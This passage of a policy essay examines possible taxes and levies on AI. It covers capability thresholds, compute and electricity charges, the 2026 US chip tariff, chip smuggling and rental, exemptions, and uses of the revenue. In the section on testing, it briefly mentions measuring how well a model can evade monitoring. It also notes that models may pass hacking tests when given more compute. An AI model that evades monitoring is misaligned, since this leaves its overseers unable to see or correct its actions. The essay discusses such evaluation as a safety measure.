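For risks from powerful models, the charge could depend on tests of dangerous abilities rather than on the amount of computation used in training. This would track the harm more closely, but governments would need to agree on a good test.

One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies use it with other measurements to set limits on new models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on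 Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149.

Pretraining loss and capability scores can improve at different speeds. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous three years or so. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital. A threshold based on loss could therefore apply long before or long after one based on scores.

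A test also has to specify how much computing the model may use while taking it. Tillman reports that some models keep improving when they get more computing per task than they ever had in training, which makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A model that fails a hacking test with $10 of computing might pass it with $1,000. Anthropic would combine tests of a model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model.

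Even a good test may not help much in setting a tax. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of damage. If the chance of this is one in 10,000, a corrective tax would be $10 million, and if it is one in 100, the tax would be $1 billion. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to choose between those amounts, and a company that pays either one may still release the model. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would instead commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a rule seems better suited to rare disasters than a tax.

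### Counting only some of the computing

Growing efficiency doesn't mean that computing has stopped mattering. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing, for both training and use, the key to AI progress. Researchers also need chips to find more efficient methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

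*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45*

With the same research labour, halving research computing would slow progress by about 27%, and cutting it by 10% would slow progress by less than 5%. Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on the exact equation behind these estimates. He argues that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this supports rules restricting research computing.

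A levy could therefore fall only on the computing that AI companies use to improve their models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload. In their example, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing before a slowdown and 20% during one. The logs are meant to verify limits on research, but a tax could use the same records. A hospital that rents an AI service would then not pay the levy directly, and the weather service would not pay it even indirectly.

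Such research is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will exactly match the work that ends up making models more capable. They would rather include some harmless work than let a company relabel research as something else. Their definition would be useful for slowing the development of powerful models, but a tax based on it would do little to slow job losses directly, because it would exempt the computing that serves customers, which is the computing that replaces workers.

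### Charging for electricity, and for layoffs

Electricity use is a better basis than computing operations for taxing the harm data centres do to their neighbours. If a new chip does the same work with half the power, the operator's charge falls by half, which is appropriate because demand on the local grid has fallen too. A rate per kilowatt-hour also doesn't need adjusting every time an AI company finds a more efficient way to train a model. It may need to vary by place and time, since using a kilowatt-hour harms neighbours more when the grid is nearly full.

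An electricity charge at current rates would do little about the other harms. If a chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and its share of the server, the charge at Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would be about 1.5 cents an hour. For a chip that rents for $3 an hour, that is 0.5% of the price, which is unlikely to save jobs. A rate high enough to save jobs would overcharge data centres for their effect on the grid.

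None of these bases measures job losses well. For creative work, a levy on AI output would at least fall on the stories and songs that compete with human ones. For jobs in general, the closest equivalent would be a charge for layoffs. American unemployment insurance already does something like this, because employers who have laid off more people usually pay a higher rate. But its records don't show whether AI caused a layoff, and a new company that uses AI from the start never has to lay anyone off.

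## Could a levy on AI hardware be collected, and who should receive it?

A levy on AI hardware would be an imprecise charge for most of AI's harms, but tape recorders were also an imprecise measure of copying. Germany chose them for its levy in 1965 because a few well-known companies sold them, and the market for AI chips is similar. Epoch AI cites a disclosure by Nvidia that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. France charges its levy on nearly twice as many phones every year. A collector of an AI levy would therefore have fewer items to count, with more money at stake in each, because a chip for an AI data centre costs tens of thousands of dollars.

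| | Phones and blank media | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pay first | A few large brands, many importers and online resellers | A few chip designers, or a larger number of data centre operators |
| Ease of seeing the hardware | Boxes of phones or discs are easy to move unnoticed | Single chips are easy to move, but thousands of them need a building and a power line |
| Resale before first use | Wholesalers may trade a phone across several borders | Server makers buy chips and sell finished servers |
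| Second-hand goods | A refurbisher may owe the levy again | A charge on the first sale ends there, while a charge on use continues |
| Mixed uses | Copied songs, personal photos, apps | AI, scientific simulation, graphics |
| Use from abroad | The owner normally has the device at hand | A customer can rent the chip from another country |

### Which company should pay?

Charging the chip designers would require the fewest declarations, but a government would struggle to charge designers outside its jurisdiction. Nvidia is American and relies mainly on factories in Taiwan, and other companies build its chips into servers in countries such as Mexico, so France could realistically charge only the company that imports the finished server. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, and those chips may have no sale price on which to base a percentage levy.

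Data centre operators are more numerous but easy to find. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, and the power company knows where that electricity goes. An operator can also report chips it designed itself or bought second-hand. The collector would miss companies with a few dozen chips in an office, but it would probably want to exempt most of them.

Trade figures in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by CCIA, an American association of technology companies, show why the choice between a flat sum and a percentage matters. The number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about three and a half times its 2019 level. A flat sum per unit, like the Dutch levy on phones, would therefore have raised 9% less in 2025 than in 2019, while a percentage of the value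 would have raised about three times as much as in 2019.

### The tariff that data centres barely pay

The United States already has a 25% tariff on some AI chips. President Trump imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. The legal text, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines the chips by two measurements:

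- **Processing performance.** This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800.
- **Memory bandwidth.** This is how many gigabytes a second the chip can exchange with its memory.

The tariff applies to chips that score between 14,000 and 17,500 and have a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, and to chips that score between 20,800 and 21,100 and have a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second.

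A customs officer can check these numbers on a data sheet, which makes the base much easier to administer than one that depends on a survey of copying habits. But the bands are narrow. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have the same peak speed, yet only the H200 is covered, because the H100's memory is slower. Nvidia's Blackwell chips for data centres are too fast for either band.

Importers of covered chips also owe nothing if the chips are for large US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid no meaningful tariff on $143.2 billion of processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the data centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow bands are probably at least as important, since they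 exclude Blackwell chips regardless of use. Ending the exemption would therefore raise little unless the government also widened the bands.

The tariff makes more sense as a charge on exports to China, as the title of Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) suggests. In December 2025 Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, explains that the resulting rule lets officials license chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Those two chips fit the tariff's two bands. An H200 made in Taiwan that passes through the United States on its way to China qualifies for none of the exemptions for American use, and the importer cannot reclaim the tariff when the chip leaves.

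In an earlier arrangement that openly charged for exports, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The Tax Policy Center pointed out at the time that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also expected companies and their buyers to find ways to avoid the charge, and cited a Wall Street estimate that the charge would raise about $2 billion.

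The 2026 tariff covers much the same sales through an import duty. IFP estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. If each chip sold for $30,000, the tariff would raise at most $7.5 billion. It would raise less if officials approved fewer sales or Chinese companies wanted fewer chips.

The government may still extend the tariff to data centres. The commerce secretary owed Trump an update on the data centre market by 1 July, but it was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In October CCIA described the data centre exemption as still under review. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the secretary wants a broad tariff that spares companies committed to manufacturing in the United States.

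CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on all chips and servers would raise the cost of building data centres by 15.6% and put about $900 billion of planned investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. The 15.6% follows if chips and servers make up 62% of the cost. The $900 billion depends on how many projects companies would cancel, and CCIA's members have an interest in a high estimate. With the same cost share, a 1% levy would add about 0.6% to the cost of a data centre. If investment responded in proportion, about $36 billion would be at risk over the five years.

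### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how much hardware can escape official notice. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. One estimate starts from allegations that chips left the lawful supply chain, then adjusts down for exaggeration and up for unreported cases. The other counts vendors and sales on the Chinese black market. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and be sold, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they largely overlap. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only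 $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries sometimes record goods in transit differently, so this gap is weaker evidence on its own.

These smugglers were evading a ban, which is a much stronger incentive to smuggle than a levy. On a $30,000 chip, a 1% levy is $300, which hardly justifies forging papers and risking prison. A 25% levy is $7,500 a chip, or $60,000 for an eight-chip server, and might well justify those risks. If Nvidia pays when it first sells a chip, a smuggler who diverts the chip later does not avoid the levy. Smuggling is a greater threat if the levy depends on where the chip ends up or what its owner does with it.

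C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, lists direct purchases by universities and research institutions as one of three likely ways that restricted Nvidia chips reach China. A government that exempted researchers from a levy would have to check such buyers too.

Renting is a larger gap than smuggling because it can be legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from Chinese chipmakers and from chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud. A company that rents chips in Malaysia imports nothing that a customs officer could inspect, unlike the French shoppers who had blank discs shipped from Germany.

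On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap in its export controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule aimed at third-party data centres. Such records would also help a tax authority, though they cover only some customers. The United States can demand them because foreign data centres want American chips, but France has no such leverage.

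### Would data centres move?

ITIF argues that a compute tax would push investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It also says AI companies are already looking abroad because American officials are resisting construction, so tax is only one reason to move. American states evidently think tax matters, since they compete for data centres with the sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions that Ramzanali describes. A small levy could plausibly affect a company's choice between two neighbouring states with similar electricity prices, but is less likely to affect its choice between Virginia and Brazil, where differences in power, permits and access to chips far outweigh a 1% levy.

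Trump wants to use tax in the opposite direction. On 20 November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to Daly and Cooper (2026) in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The plans at stake include €18 billion that Amazon's cloud business has said it will invest in Germany next year, partly for data centres, and €13 billion that Google has committed to Finland, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*.

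Deutscher also notes that it is unclear which buildings would count, because many cloud data centres run ordinary software alongside AI. An American company might avoid the tax by renting space from a foreign owner. The government would then have to tax the rent, which is much closer to a tax on imported services than to a tax on construction.

### One per cent of a training run

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

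*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours*

The company needs about 28,900 chips to finish in 100 days. The table is based on an assumed price of $3 an hour to rent each chip or $30,000 to buy it, and an assumed chip life of four years.

| Charge | Amount charged on | Levy at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| On rent | 69.4 million hours × $3 = $208 million | $2.1 million |
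| On purchase | 28,900 chips × $30,000 = $868 million | $8.7 million |
| On purchase, counting only this run's 100 days | $59 million | $0.6 million |

The levy on purchase is larger in total, but it covers everything the chips do for four years. This training run's share of it is less than a third of the levy on rent. Rent also covers electricity, buildings, staff and the operator's profit, so the same percentage applies to a larger sum. A purchase levy would need a rate of about 3.5% to raise as much from this run.

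A levy on rent also changes with the market price. If a shortage pushes rents up to $5 an hour, the levy rises to $3.5 million even though the company does no more computing. A levy on purchase stays the same for chips the company already owns, but it amounts to more per hour of use when chips are sometimes idle. If they run only two thirds of the time, the levy per hour of use is 50 percent higher than if they ran constantly.

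A charge on purchase is clearly simpler to collect. The buyer pays once, on an invoice that already exists, and nobody has to meter chip-hours or invent a rent for a company that uses its own chips. At 1%, neither charge would stop or noticeably slow the training run.

Most of the revenue would come from computing other than this run. A 1% levy on Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $100 million, nearly fifty times the rent-based levy on this run. For the United States as a whole, a 1% levy on the processing units in Hsiao's figures would have raised $1.4 billion in six months, or about $2.9 billion a year, though some of those machines have nothing to do with AI.

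### Exemptions for science, graphics and small users

The American tariff shows how an exemption can favour large users. It exempts a data centre only if the site adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. The 28,900 chips in the example would draw about 40 megawatts, so a new building for them alone would not qualify, while a site three times the size would. This rule suits a policy of encouraging very large data centres, but a levy meant to spare small users would need to exempt small sites instead.

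The other definitions are broad. "Research and development" includes the systematic application of knowledge to produce useful services, which seems to cover training a commercial chatbot. A "startup" is what US securities law calls an emerging growth company, which can have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. If a levy used these definitions to protect science and small firms, many AI laboratories could probably qualify under at least one of them.

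A free allowance would avoid the need to judge what each buyer uses its chips for. If the first 5 million chip-hours a year carried no levy, a university with 500 chips could run them day and night and owe nothing, while the company in the example would still pay on 93% of its training run. The law would have to treat companies with the same owner as one, or the company could avoid the levy by splitting the work among 14 subsidiaries. Cloud providers would also need to know which customers have the same owner. An allowance is harder to apply to a levy on purchase, but the government could exempt each buyer's first few hundred chips.

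Graphics use is easier to exempt by hardware specification, because gaming cards have much slower memory than data centre chips. Charging the levy only on chips above a minimum memory bandwidth would spare people who play games or run AI models at home, but not a film studio that renders its pictures on data centre chips. The studio could apply for a refund, but most French businesses never claim the levy refunds they are due on their phones, so an exemption at the time of purchase would probably work better.

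### Charging for AI from abroad

A country that cannot reach the chips can also tax what customers pay to use them. Wyden's plan for taxing data centre revenue would do this if an operator tried to avoid the tax by putting a data centre in space and labelling it a non-US asset, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments to the operator. At a rate of 3%, a customer with a bill of $1 million would send $970,000 to the operator and $30,000 to the Treasury.

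The same method could apply to a data centre in Malaysia. It works because the government can find the businesses that buy AI services, which keep accounts and already file tax returns. In the *Opus* case, by contrast, the Dutch could find the seller but not thousands of households. Asking a household to withhold 60 cents from a $20 subscription would be impractical, so the AI company or the app store would have to pay the levy on consumer subscriptions.

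The calculation is harder if the levy covers only computing, because an AI subscription also pays for software, research and profit. If a French firm spends €100,000 on a service and computing makes up 40% of the price, a 1% levy comes to €400. Only the provider knows what share of the price goes to computing. The law could apply the levy to the full price, for a charge of €1,000, unless the provider supplies evidence of a lower share. German courts put a similar burden of proof on PC sellers who claim the lower rate for business machines.

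A simpler option is to tax the whole service. About 170 countries have a VAT, and Bloomberg Government reports that Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation suggests extending it to digital services not yet covered. A VAT treats domestic and foreign providers alike. But businesses can normally reclaim it, so it would do little to slow job losses.

Neither method covers the training a company does abroad before bringing the model home. The finished model is a file, and the company can copy it to a data centre in France without buying a service. The levy would apply to the answers the model gives in France but not to the 69 million chip-hours used to train it.

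### Who has a claim?

A levy on AI hardware would have no defined group of claimants, unlike private copying levies, whose claimants argue mostly about their shares. The people harmed by AI may include illustrators, families with higher electricity bills and clerks who have lost their jobs, and they do not all live where the chips are. The EU's Court of Justice assigns private copying money to the country where the copying happens. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with an AI service that runs in Virginia, under that rule the United States would collect the levy, although the people who lost their jobs would be in the Philippines.

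Neighbours of data centres are the easiest group to pay individually, because a utility knows its customers and could deduct the money from their bills. Some of this compensation may not need a levy. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, pledged to cover the utility costs of their computing, according to Nextgov. Daly and Cooper report that the Senate has passed a bill to make data centres pay for their energy and for upgrades to the transmission network. If companies keep the pledge or the bill becomes law, a levy for the same costs would charge them twice.

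Workers displaced by AI are harder to identify, because an employer can cut jobs for several reasons at once. If each worker had to prove that AI was the cause, many would fail because they lack access to the company's records. Paying everyone who loses a job avoids this problem, just as a levy on every phone avoids having to find out who copied. But it would also make the payment an addition to unemployment insurance, with little connection to AI.

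The table shows what $2.9 billion a year, the result of a 1% levy on American imports of processing units, could pay for.

| Use of the money | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal payments to about 340 million residents | About $8 each |
| Payments of $20,000 to people who lose their jobs | About 143,000 people |
| A wealth fund that spends a 4% return | About $115 million from each year's deposit, every year |
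| General budget | 0.16% of expected payroll tax revenue |

Equal payments require no proof of harm, but at this rate they would be too small to matter. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* notes that some supporters want a compute tax to fund a universal basic income. Paying every resident $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 14 times the total value of the imports, so no levy rate on those imports could fund it.

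### A fund or the general budget?

Several American politicians prefer a fund earmarked for a stated purpose. Senator Mark Kelly proposes an AI Horizon Fund to invest in workers. The Tax Foundation says Kelly has not specified how the industry would contribute, though taxes on its profits or revenue are among the options. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a token tax that would pay into a sovereign wealth fund.

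Bloomberg Government also reports that the law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend has suggested that AI companies pay their tax in shares instead of cash. Acquiring a public stake in the companies is one of three purposes that ITEP, a tax policy research group, gives for taxing AI. The shares would gain value if AI made the companies rich, whether or not they kept buying chips. But shares would be a poor way to help someone who needs to pay rent next month, and they could make the government reluctant to regulate companies it partly owns.

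An earmarked fund makes it easier to see whether the money reaches the people whose losses justified the levy. But it can outlast its purpose, because the organisations that receive its grants will defend it, as French cultural groups defend their quarter of the copying levy. A fund that relies on chip sales could also shrink as claims on it rise, if companies buy fewer new chips but use their existing ones to replace more workers.

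If the levy goes into the general budget, the legislature can spend it wherever the need is greatest, including on harms that nobody foresaw when the levy began, or on something unrelated. Proceeds from the American chip tariff already go to the Treasury, and the tariff's legal purpose is national security. A president could not easily turn it into a fund for artists or clerks without Congress.

A government could also compensate people who lose their jobs from the general budget, without a hardware levy. In line with the rule that Albrecht defends, it could leave business inputs untaxed and raise the money through an ordinary tax on income or consumption. It could then base payments on what workers have lost without having to base the tax on the number of chips imported.

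For the most serious risks, there may be nobody to compensate yet. If a powerful model could help someone cause a disaster, the whole population is at risk, and money paid afterwards might be of little use to them. Spending the levy on inspectors and safety tests would be more sensible than sending everyone $8. A government could also base the rate on the estimated cost of inspection, without having to estimate the cost of a disaster.
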